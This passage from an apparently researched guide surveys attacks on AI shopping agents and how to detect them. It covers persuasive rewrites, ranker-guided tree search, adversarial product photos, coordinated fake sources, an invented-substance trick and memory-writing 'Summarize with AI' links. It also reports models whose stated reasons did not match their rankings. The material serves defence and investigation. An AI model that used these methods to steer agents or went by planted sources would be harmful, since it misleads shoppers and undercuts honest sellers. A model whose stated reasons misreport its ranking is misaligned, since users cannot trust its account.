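The results of these studies are hard to compare because each used its own products, prompts and measure of success. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 15 methods under the same conditions in *GEO-BENCH*. Each test consisted of a request, a list of at most ten items, and one target whose description the method could change. All 729 items in their collection served as targets. The ranker, a language model that puts the whole list in order, received every list in ten shuffled orders before and after the edit. They used the target's median rank, which removes much of the position effect.

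They report the result as normalised rank gain (NRG):

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L - 1}$$

Here $r$ is the median rank, with 1 the best, and $L$ is the number of items in the list. Suppose the headphones in listing F move from seventh to fourth out of ten after their seller rewrites the description. The NRG is $(7-4)/(10-1) = 0.33$. A jump from last place to first gives 1, and a product that falls gets a negative value. On a ten-item list, multiplying the NRG by nine gives the number of places gained.

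| Edit to the description | What the seller needs | Average NRG | Places gained in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token strings (three methods) | The ranker's weights | 0.013–0.031 | 0.1–0.3 |
| One persuasive addition, written without feedback | Any language model | 0.053 | 0.5 |
| The six most effective styles of rewriting | Any language model | 0.079–0.125 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Tree search, with feedback from the ranker | Repeated queries to the ranker | 0.179 | 1.6 |

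These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, the main ranker. The averages look small because many products hardly moved, but some jumped. Tree search moved 24% of all targets from a lower place to first.

The token strings did worst, even though the researchers had optimised them on this ranker's own weights. They used a different prompt for the optimisation because a seller would not normally know the operator's standing instructions. Changing the prompt removed most of the strings' effect, but persuasive wording kept more of its effect. A seller who obtained the operator's prompt might do better with token strings, but Nimase and colleagues did not test this.

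The same small model wrote both the single persuasive addition and the tree-search texts, but it gained more than three times as much in the tree search, where it could see the rankings. The search needed only about 74 queries per product on average, few enough for many sellers to run. Its lead over the best rewriting style is less certain. On Llama-3.1-8B the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest ranker to influence, the two methods tied.

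Four of the ten rewriting styles had almost no effect: more fluent text, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words. Nimase and colleagues note that this agrees with C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which Puerto and colleagues found most rewriting strategies ineffective. The styles that worked included adding statistics, quotations or citations, and sounding more authoritative.

Nimase and colleagues class all ten styles as "white-hat", meaning legitimate. That is generous, because a model given only the product description has probably made up any statistics it adds. Yu and colleagues count added quotations, sources and statistics as fabrication or inflation. The four styles they accept as legitimate are the four that gained almost nothing in GEO-BENCH. A rewrite strong enough to change the ranking has therefore often changed the product's claims too, and an investigator can check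 those claims.

The benchmark also shows that a single reported success rate is weak evidence of how well a method works. Nimase and colleagues took the texts produced by StealthRank, one of the token-string methods, and scored them twice on the same ranker. StealthRank's own evaluation script gave an average gain of 0.25, and the shared test gave 0.05. On one set of products, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The two scripts formatted the conversation, the product list and the request differently, and the shared test also took the median over ten orders. The researchers did not measure the effect of each difference separately. A vendor who promises a specific gain in AI rankings may have measured it honestly and still be wrong about a live agent, which uses yet another format.

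All four language models in the benchmark are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on all four, so the order may hold for newer models too. The sizes of the gains probably won't hold, because they varied more than threefold among these four. In the November 2026 test, a hidden note to the agent almost never won.

### Many altered listings never reach the generator

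GEO-BENCH gives each edited listing directly to the ranker, but a real agent has to find the listing first. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks across retrieval, reranking and generation, using Amazon product data. The retriever passed ten listings to the reranker, which passed the top five to the generator, which recommended three. The researchers edited listings that the reranker had originally ranked tenth, so none would have reached the generator unedited.

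The researchers ran each attack in two ways. In the older method, the ten retrieved listings stay fixed, so the altered one can't drop out of the search results. In the end-to-end test, they put the altered listing back in the index and reran the search. The table gives averages over two types of retriever, one that matches words and one that matches meanings.

| Attack | Reaches the reranker | Reaches the generator | Recommended | Recommended when retrieval is fixed |
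|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| CORE, reviews | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| Tree search | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Plain instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Token strings (three methods) | 71.3–76.8% | 2.3–4.8% | 0.8–2.0% | 1.3–2.3% |

The full search weakens the plain instruction most. This attack adds the same block of unrelated commands to every product listing, so the listing matches the shopper's query less well and the retriever drops it in four cases out of ten. When the retrieved listings are held fixed, the same instruction succeeds three times as often, which is why earlier studies made such attacks look more dangerous than they are.

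The retriever drops about a quarter of the listings that contain token strings, and the reranker leaves most of the others near the bottom. The researchers optimised these strings to change the generator's answer, which doesn't help a listing get through the earlier stages. The reranker does often move tree-search listings up, but only to between sixth and tenth place, so they are removed when the list is cut to five.

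Although a retriever can block other attacks, it helps CORE's reasoning text, which is the exception in doing better in the full search than with fixed retrieval. The text repeats the shopper's request several times, so the retriever ranks it higher.

Testing an attack in only one list position can also distort the results, because part of its success may come from that position. CORE's own tests always put the target last of ten, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*. Yin and colleagues moved altered listings between sixth and tenth place and found that their reranker favoured the listings when they came later, while the generator favoured them when they came earlier.

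The success rates would probably be lower than 40% to 54% against a commercial agent. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, as both the reranker and the generator, partly because it is easy to attack. They gave the model only titles and bullet points. Real agents also receive ratings, reviews and sales figures, which a seller can't change by editing the description.

So if F's page contains a command to the agent, the investigator shouldn't assume that the command explains the recommendation. F was retrieved and recommended despite the command, possibly because of something else on the page. A long passage that repeats the wording of likely requests is a more plausible cause.

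### Product photographs that look different to the model

Agents that work from screenshots or product images can also misread them. Mo and colleagues imagined a seller who hides a written message in a photograph. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) change the pixels slightly, without adding a message, so that a model mistakes the object for something else.

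An image encoder, the part of a model that processes pictures, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and similar objects get similar numbers. The attacker starts with the seller's photograph $x_0$ and a target picture $t$, such as a luxury watch, and looks for an altered image $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \sum_k \text{sim}\big(f_k(x), f_k(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

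The $f_k$ are several publicly available encoders, and sim measures how close two lists of numbers are. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the picture looking almost unchanged to people. Zhang and colleagues usually set it to 8/255, so each pixel's red, green and blue values (0 to 255) could change by at most 8. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's model, because changes that mislead the public encoders often mislead commercial models too.

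In one demonstration, the researchers showed models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio G-Shock. With the original photographs, every model recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the $50 watch's photograph so that it numerically resembled a Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, with a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch". They had replaced one product's image with a picture of a watch made of candy, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. When the researchers instead altered a photograph of a real Apple Watch to resemble the candy one, most models switched to a cheaper Samsung. To use this against a rival, a seller would need a way to put the altered photograph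 on the rival's listing.

The instruction hierarchy offers no protection here, because the picture contains no instruction. The model answers honestly about an object that it has misidentified.

The shopping cases are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the technique works. In a larger test of the same technique, the researchers altered eight photographs of historical events to make models call them fake. This worked in 37.5% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and in every attempt with a Gemini image model. Rates for product photographs could be quite different. The Atlas demonstration also used a screenshot instead of a live shop, where Atlas could have opened the product page and read the description.

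Visible text makes the attack harder because models read words in pictures well. The researchers had to allow changes four times as large to disguise a medicine box that had a name printed on it. A watch with a clear brand name on its face may be harder to disguise than an unmarked one.

### What automatic detectors catch

A shop or an auditor can screen listings automatically before an agent reads them. One long-standing method measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

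$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Gibberish has a high perplexity. In GEO-BENCH, the token strings raised a description's perplexity by a factor of 1.6 to 9. The more effective methods all lowered it, because language models assign high probability to the kind of prose they write. A perplexity filter therefore misses the more effective attacks, though it catches the token strings, which hardly work.

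Nimase and colleagues also tried a keyword filter with a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". They had a language model, the LLM judge, read each description and estimate whether its purpose was to influence a ranking system. The judge separated altered from original text well, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered description gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

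A filter needs a threshold, however, and a low one wrongly flags honest sellers' descriptions. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of original descriptions, the same false-positive rate as the keyword filter. They then replaced each flagged edit with its original text and measured how much of the rank gain remained.

| Edit | NRG before filtering | Judge's AUROC | Edits the judge flags | NRG after the judge | NRG after the keyword filter |
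|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank token strings | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Tree search, Llama as attacker | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Tree search, Qwen as attacker | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 |

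The rewrite that combines all styles has an AUROC of 0.91 but keeps 0.108 of its 0.125 gain. An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose every altered description scores higher than 91 of 100 originals and lower than the other nine, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. A filter that may flag only six originals needs a threshold above the seventh-highest original score. Every altered description scores below that threshold, so the filter catches none of them.

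The actual judge flagged 31% of these rewrites but removed only 14% of the gain, because most of the rewrites it flagged hadn't moved the product up. It passed more than 90% of the rewrites that took a product to first place.

The two filters catch different edits, so using both helps. When descriptions were flagged if either filter caught them, and 10% of originals were flagged, no rewriting style kept a gain above 0.046, but tree search with the Qwen model still kept 0.081. Thresholds also work poorly when moved from one shop to another. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on four collections of products flagged 43% of the original descriptions in the fifth.

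Yin and colleagues report a much better result from further training Prompt Guard, a small ready-made detector of prompt injections, on altered and clean listings from 104 searches. Before this training, it caught most plain instructions but almost none of the CORE texts. Afterwards, its F1 score averaged 96.9% over the seven attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

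That score comes from a test in which half the listings were altered. With one altered listing for every nine clean ones, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the flags were wrong. Those figures imply that the guard caught roughly 95% of the altered listings and flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At the same error rates, about four in five flags would be wrong in a shop where one listing in 100 is altered.

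The training also explains much of the gap between the two studies. Yin and colleagues trained their guard on examples of the same seven attacks they later tested it on, and only the searches were new. Nimase and colleagues gave their judge no examples. A marketplace that knows how current attacks are written can probably train a good detector for them. That detector may not catch next year's attacks, especially once sellers can test their text against it, which attackers couldn't do in either study.

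SCI-Defense, the system from Yu and colleagues, looks for signs of persuasion instead of the patterns of known attacks. An LLM judge gives each listing a score from 0 to 1 for five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice the strongest device decides. If its score is $m$, and $m$ is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is normally

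$$S = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)$$

and the system flags anything from 0.55 up. A listing whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets 0.53 and passes, while one with 0.8 gets 0.59 and doesn't. The valve hose scored 0.9 for its story, which makes 0.65. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason, so the seller can appeal.

It detected 90% of CORE's reasoning texts and 96% of its reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At that rate, a shop with a million honest listings would have 12,000 of them wrongly flagged. A perplexity filter caught only 3% to 5% of the same attacks.

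SCI-Defense rarely catches text that doesn't contain an argument. It flagged only 2% to 3% of rewrites that used a more confident tone or added statistics. Another attack, which listed every conceivable user and purpose for the product, improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches, but SCI-Defense caught it in only 1 of 120 cases. GEO-BENCH's judge also failed to flag most of the authoritative rewrites, so this kind of detector seems to miss manipulation that relies on a confident tone.

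The high detection rates call for some caution because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and did the judging, and it may be better at detecting text in its own style. Another reason is that one author works at TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

### What a shopper can see without tools

A shopper can learn very little from the recommendation alone and has to open the listing. As Pfrommer and colleagues note, nobody can tell from an answer whether the model was manipulated without knowing how it would have ranked the unaltered pages.

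Gibberish and commands to an AI are obvious to anyone who can see them. Copying all the text on the page into a plain text editor reveals words that the seller hid with a tiny font or a matching background colour, but not text that exists only in the product feed.

CORE-style text is visible and fairly easy to recognise. The seller's own description contains a customer's story in the first person, criticises competitors by name and ends with a verdict. It also tends to be long. In Yu and colleagues' test, the altered listings had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones. A length limit caught more than 80% of the attacks. Sellers can get around the limit by writing less, but shortened versions reached the top three in fewer than 20% of cases, compared with 51% for the full text.

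A fluent rewrite with an invented statistic looks like any other product description, so the shopper can detect it only by checking the statistic, for instance against the manufacturer's specifications or an independent test. When a claim relies on other web pages, the shopper has to check those too, because the seller may have planted them.

Altered photographs sometimes show faint patterns at high resolution, but the agent's description of the product is a better clue. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of worn-out, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, the chatbot Grok recommended them over new shoes and mentioned Air Jordans in its answer. A brand name in the agent's answer that appears nowhere in the listing is a strong warning sign. A short answer can leave the brand out, so the shopper should ask the agent to describe the product in the photograph in detail and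 to read out any text on it. A reverse image search is less dependable because the same alterations can mislead it. Google's returned results for Elon Musk when the researchers gave it an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

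## Check the sources the agent relied on

Besides reading the product listing, a shopping agent usually searches the web for reviews, rankings and discussions. A seller can write those too, often under another name. So even if the listing is honest, the agent may have recommended the product because of something the seller wrote on a page the shopper never opens.

### How planted pages reach the agent

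The seller of headphones F could publish its own ranking of the best headphones for people who wear glasses, with F in first place. The title would match the shopper's request almost word for word, so a retriever will probably score the page highly, and the agent may cite it like any other review. The shopper can give the page less weight if it carries the seller's name, but if the site has a neutral name, she has to find out who runs it.

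Forum posts are harder to trace. A seller can praise F from several accounts, or pay other people to do it, and the posts will look like ordinary buyers' experiences. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, so the posts may also reach an agent quickly.

Such pages normally compete with honest ones. A seller can avoid this competition by writing about something nobody else covers, such as a new brand or an invented term, because a search then returns little else. The same lack of coverage can hurt a new brand. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation tools, invented a brand with an official FAQ and planted a fake investigation of it on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Google's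 AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all followed the investigation rather than the FAQ, and repeated the founder's name and the city it gave.

An unknown seller can benefit just as easily. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test, presented by the marketing agency Fractl, that put an invented company next to five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

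An auditor looking for a planted page has to check the same assistant and interface the shopper used, because a page that determines one assistant's answer may never reach another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to the public web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each. On average, only 5.4% of the websites that either assistant displayed for a question appeared in both answers, and in 76.7% of comparisons the two answers had no website in common. Even ChatGPT's developer interface, which auditors often use because it is easier to automate, shared only 12% of its displayed websites with the version shoppers see.

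### Why rival sellers join in

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed early on in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that web pages could steer live search assistants. They built a website with 50 pages about invented products and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. They hid an instruction to the assistant in tiny white text on some of the pages.

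Without any hidden text, Bing always recommended both of two comparable cameras, A and B. With a hidden instruction on A's page, it recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. Since Bing already recommended A every time, the difference came entirely from it recommending B less often. In another test, an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without an instruction and 59.4% with one, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). The instruction also worked when it was on a different page from the product, so a product page with no hidden instruction doesn't rule out this kind of steering.

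In most of these tests, the researchers told the assistant to search their own website, so the pages didn't have to rank in search results. The models are also old. In the November 2026 test with Christmas presents, a hidden note almost never worked. Microsoft told Nestaas and colleagues that it was building more protection into Bing.

Their analysis of the sellers' incentives has aged better. They asked for a recommendation among four competing products and varied how many of the pages carried hidden instructions. If $r(\cdot, n)$ is how often the assistant recommends a seller's product when $n$ of its three rivals attack, the results had this pattern:

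$$r(\text{attack}, n) > r(\text{idle}, n) \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad \text{but} \qquad r(\text{attack}, 3) < r(\text{idle}, 0)$$

Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but when all four attack, each does worse than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Shoppers were also worse off, because Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

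Sellers probably have the same incentive to plant reviews and rankings, which they can defend as a response to what their rivals already do. An investigator who finds a suspicious page favouring F should therefore also check the pages that favour C.

### Several sources that agree

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models recommend a product because of planted pages. They gave 13 models 44 requests for a product or service in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They ran each request once with real search results and six times with planted material among them, for a total of 308 cases per model. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the 13 models, judged whether each answer recommended the product that the planted pages promoted. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdicts on a sample of the answers.

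| Planted material | Average endorsement rate, 13 models | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search summary, with a neutral page behind it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different-looking sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
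| A false authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The first row matches the November test. Models have become good at ignoring hidden commands, but they do much worse when the page contains no command and looks like evidence.

Across all six kinds of material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product, while GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in 0.8% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. With the chain of citing sources, 15% of the answers that counted as failures for the attacker still moved noticeably towards the planted product without recommending it.

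Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted sources with Gemini 3 Flash. When the sources looked different from one another, the endorsement rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source three times had no more effect than showing it once, and its place in the search results made no significant difference. So the model responds to sources that appear independent, which a seller can easily fake with a page that looks like a news site, another that looks like an institute's, and a forum thread.

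The two most resistant models seem to resist for different reasons. Sonnet sometimes pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less than Sonnet, which suggests that it relied more on what it had learned in training. That training helps little with unfamiliar products. When the researchers asked for add-ons for AI agents and planted three sources that all supported an invented one, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and Sonnet in none. But Sonnet's caution can also hurt honest newcomers. With no planted material, it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent platform, or an add-on for it in 8 of 10 cases.

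Instructions to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the rates for all three models that received them, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A shopper can add such a request to her prompt, but it isn't reliable protection.

The researchers measured these rates after putting the seller's pages at the top of the search results. In a live search, many of those pages would never rank that high, for much the same reasons that the retriever drops altered listings.

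### A true statement about a substance that doesn't exist

It is easy to reach the top of the search results if nobody else writes about the subject. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) built an attack around this in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*. The seller adds a sentence such as "Does not contain blizyester" to its listing, which is true because blizyester doesn't exist. An agent that doesn't recognise the word searches for it and finds only pages that the seller planted, which link blizyester to dementia. The agent then prefers the only product listed as free of it, to protect the user.

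The planted text also casts doubt on rivals without naming them. According to the text, leading brands already label their products as free of blizyester, and a product without the label may still contain it. Competitors that have never heard of blizyester won't have the label, so their products seem like a possible health risk.

Davidson and colleagues call this an on-policy attack because the agent does only what its developers want. It looks up missing information, takes a warning about harm seriously, and gives a clear recommendation. The listing contains no command for the agent to refuse, and every sentence in it is true.

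They tested a stronger and a weaker commercial model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each trial, the model ranked seven listings, one of which carried the sentence. The listings came from four domains: beauty products, food supplements, job postings and holiday rentals. Combining five invented terms, five fake abstracts and ten samples of listings gave 250 trials for each model, domain and condition. The researchers simulated the search by giving the model a prepared abstract as if its search had found it. They present the attack as something a seller could do and don't claim that anyone has done it.

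The main measure is how often the listing with the sentence ends up in the top two. The table shows averages over the models, with that listing placed in the middle of the list.

| Domain | Sentence alone | Fake abstract returned by the search | Fake abstract in the user's own message, before the listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |
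| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is an upper limit, since sellers can't write in the user's message. The instruction hierarchy probably accounts for part of the drop from the last column to the middle one.

The middle column combines models that behaved very differently. With the sentence added, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the listing higher in most domains, while GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the two Grok models mostly ranked it about the same or lower. More reasoning effort did not reliably protect the susceptible models.

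An average can also hide a risk to the seller. Let $b$ be the share of listings in the top two before the change. Then

$$P(\text{top 2}) = b\,(1 - \text{exit rate}) + (1-b)\,\text{entry rate}$$

where the exit rate is the share of the top listings that drop out after the change, and the entry rate is the share of the others that move in. Suppose $b$ is 30%, the exit rate 40% and the entry rate 20%. The result is 32%, so the attack seems to do almost nothing, although it has cost four in ten of the best-placed sellers their position. The GPT models often pushed out beauty products and supplements that had ranked well before, so a seller whose product already does well has a reason not to try this.

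**How often the agents searched.** The attack only works if the agent looks up the invented term without being told to. In a separate test, Davidson and colleagues recorded the models' real search queries. Both Claude models searched for the term frequently in every domain, and within each family the stronger model searched more than the weaker one. More reasoning effort generally led to more searches. The fake abstract had the most influence on the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models that searched most often.

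The true search rate on a first shopping request could be higher or lower than in this test. The models were limited to one search, and some might have looked up the term on a second. But the instructions also asked them to do whatever they needed to be confident about the products "and any ingredients involved", which few shoppers would write. Portfolio.hu's *Egy mondat, amely átírhatja a rangsort* notes that the models' willingness to search depended strongly on the instructions.

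**The sentence usually needs the planted pages to work.** By itself, it had no significant effect on most models in most domains. Being free of an unknown substance is neither good nor bad until something connects the substance with harm. The search alone wasn't enough either, since even Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to their usual rankings when the simulated search returned nothing. An investigator who sees only the listing will therefore find a harmless sentence, and one who looks for web pages praising the product won't find any.

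### Why agents can't simply distrust new words

When the researchers asked the models directly whether the abstract was genuine, seven of the eight called it fake in 98% to 100% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. The same models rarely raised the issue while ranking products. Opus 4.8 identified the search result as manipulation most consistently, but in at most 10% of its explanations in any domain.

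Models have trouble telling invented terms from real ones that are new, so telling agents to ignore any term that looks made up would be unreliable. Davidson and colleagues had the models score how real various names sounded, then measured how well the scores separated invented terms from real ingredients and laws. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For ingredients and laws that had been known for decades, the AUROC was at least 0.98. For those that first became public in 2023, it was between 0.66 and 0.93, depending on the model. For those from February to September 2026, after the models' reported training data ended, it was 0.56 to 0.71.

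A rule against unfamiliar terms would therefore penalize honest sellers with a new ingredient almost as often as dishonest sellers with an invented one. It would also hide real warnings about newly discovered hazards, since the terms for those are unfamiliar too.

### Stated reasons and actual rankings

The models gave written reasons for their rankings, which most investigators would read first. Davidson and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5, to classify these explanations, and compared each one that mentioned the invented term with what had happened to the listing's rank. The explanation didn't match the change in rank in about 30% of cases. For example, an explanation might cite the missing substance as a point in the product's favour when the product had not moved up. When explanations described the term as neutral, the rank had in fact changed about half the time, though there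 were only 83 such explanations.

Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since each comparison used only one run with the sentence and one without. But in one case Opus 4.8 called the abstract fabricated and still moved the product up.

Another explanation from Opus 4.8 contains a visible reasoning error. The model used the full ingredient lists in the beauty listings to correctly note that none of the seven products contained the invented extract. It still gave credit to the only product that guaranteed the extract's absence.

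The GPT models left the term out of 50% to 66% of their explanations for products and nearly all of those for jobs and rentals. When GPT 5.4 did mention the term, it sometimes treated the sentence as confusing copy. These models may have resisted the attack mostly by ignoring the sentence, which would be poor protection against a real hazard. For rentals, several models misread the sentence as a drawback because the invented clauses sounded like protections for the tenant.

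An investigator can therefore use a stated reason as a lead, but has to measure the sentence's effect separately. An answer that praises a product for lacking something obscure is worth following up, but the sentence may have influenced the answer even without such praise.

### Marketplace rules don't cover this

The blizyester sentence would also comply with most marketplaces' rules. Davidson and colleagues examined the policies of 15 platforms, five each for products, jobs and rentals. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, which the sentence does. Three product marketplaces (Amazon, eBay and TikTok Shop) forbid false or denigrating claims about competitors, but the sentence doesn't mention any. Eight platforms forbid tricks such as hidden text or keyword stuffing, but the sentence is visible and short.

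None of the 15 forbids content designed to manipulate an AI agent that reads the listing. Opus 4.8 did the classifying and two of the researchers spot-checked it, so the survey can suggest where the rules have gaps but can't replace a legal reading. The researchers propose an "instruction integrity" clause that would ban such content. They admit that platforms could enforce it only through spot checks, because working out what every listing might lead an agent to search for would cost too much.

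### Copies of real shops

An agent can pick the right product but send the shopper to a fake store. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports research by Podqi, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other assistants where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. For Stussy, a streetwear brand, Perplexity recommended a fake shop whose address added "us-" to the brand's name, and called it the official site.

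Podqi monitors the web for infringements of intellectual property, so it profits when brands worry about this. Its figure also combines several kinds of bad website, and an answer that draws on one doesn't necessarily tell the shopper to buy there. Netcraft asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retail brands, and its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a much lower rate of malicious links, 1.7%. Netcraft sells protection against online fraud, so it also profits from such worry. The two tests used different questions and counted different things, and neither rate measures how many shoppers lose money.

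Fake shops are common. CBS News reports that the data company Spokeo had found 65 sites imitating 60 brands by 15 November 2026. AI tools let a scammer copy a shop's logo, photographs and descriptions within hours.

The copies do best when the real shop has no website. TechSpot's *PSA* describes how ChatGPT linked to clones of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer, and Russell & Bromley, a shoe and bag brand. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website, but people still searched for it. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found the clones and suggested that somebody might have poisoned ChatGPT's model. But OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which fits the simpler explanation that the links came from search.

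A shopper's best check is the shop's web address, taken from the brand's packaging, an earlier order or the company that now owns the brand, rather than from the agent. A copied logo and convincing photographs don't show that a site is genuine. Discounts of up to 80%, a missing telephone number and a request for payment by bank transfer are all good reasons to stop.

### Traces of a planted source

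The shopper should save the answer and its links straight away, because the same question may bring up different products and sources an hour later. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that Gemini attaches sources to the statements they support, while ChatGPT's web version lists them for the answer as a whole. With ChatGPT, the shopper therefore has to open the links to find which page a claim came from. If no linked page contains the claim, the agent may have used a page it didn't cite, relied on its training, or invented the claim.

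**A single origin.** Five pages that agree are weak evidence if they all draw on the same source. An investigator can trace the citations back to where they end, and compare the pages for the same unusual phrases, photographs, figures or mistakes. Shared owners, contact details or advertising accounts are stronger evidence of a common origin. Some repetition is innocent, since honest sites also copy press releases, but those copies still count as one source.

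**A very recent domain.** Public registration records usually show when a website's address was registered. A six-week-old review site is suspicious if its top-ranked product comes from an equally new brand. An old address is only weak evidence that a source is trustworthy, because anyone can buy an expired address or post on an established site such as Medium.

**No independent test.** In a real comparison of headphones, the reviewer explains how they measured the noise cancelling, gives results for the losers and usually finds some fault with the winner. A ranking written by the seller tends to repeat the specifications from each product page. The investigator can check whether the site has ever ranked one of the seller's products badly, and whether anyone without a stake in the sale has handled the product.

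One sign of manipulation is **a decisive fact found nowhere else**, as in the blizyester attack. If the recommendation depends on an unfamiliar substance, standard or award, the shopper can search for that term without the product's name and see who else uses it. She can also ask the agent, in a new conversation, whether the term and the study behind it are real. The models were bad at recognising new ingredients, so an answer of "fake" is only a reason to look more closely.

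Something real but new has usually been documented by people who don't sell the product. When Davidson and colleagues collected new ingredients for their comparison, they found them in safety notices to the American food regulator, suppliers' announcements, trade-show launches and peer-reviewed papers. The names in a study don't prove that it is real. One of the fake abstracts listed Mount Sinai and McGill as its authors' institutions and *Environment International*, a real journal, as its publisher. The journal's website would have shown that it never published the article.

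## Check the assistant's memory and the model behind it

A planted page can steer an agent only while the agent's search finds it. A false note in the assistant's saved memory or a preference in the model's weights can last much longer. The user can read and delete the note, but even the developer can't look up a brand preference among billions of weights.

### How a "Summarize with AI" button writes to memory

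In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were planting recommendations in people's assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, and the link's address contains a prompt the company wrote. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant opens and runs the prompt. Besides requesting the summary the reader wanted, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

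If the assistant complies, it saves a note. When the reader asks for a recommendation weeks later, she has probably forgotten the button, and the assistant treats the note as her own preference.

The instruction hierarchy may even help the attacker here, because the company's request arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says that hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages can also write to memory, and so can prompts that people copy and paste, but in the trend it observed, companies used links.

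Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

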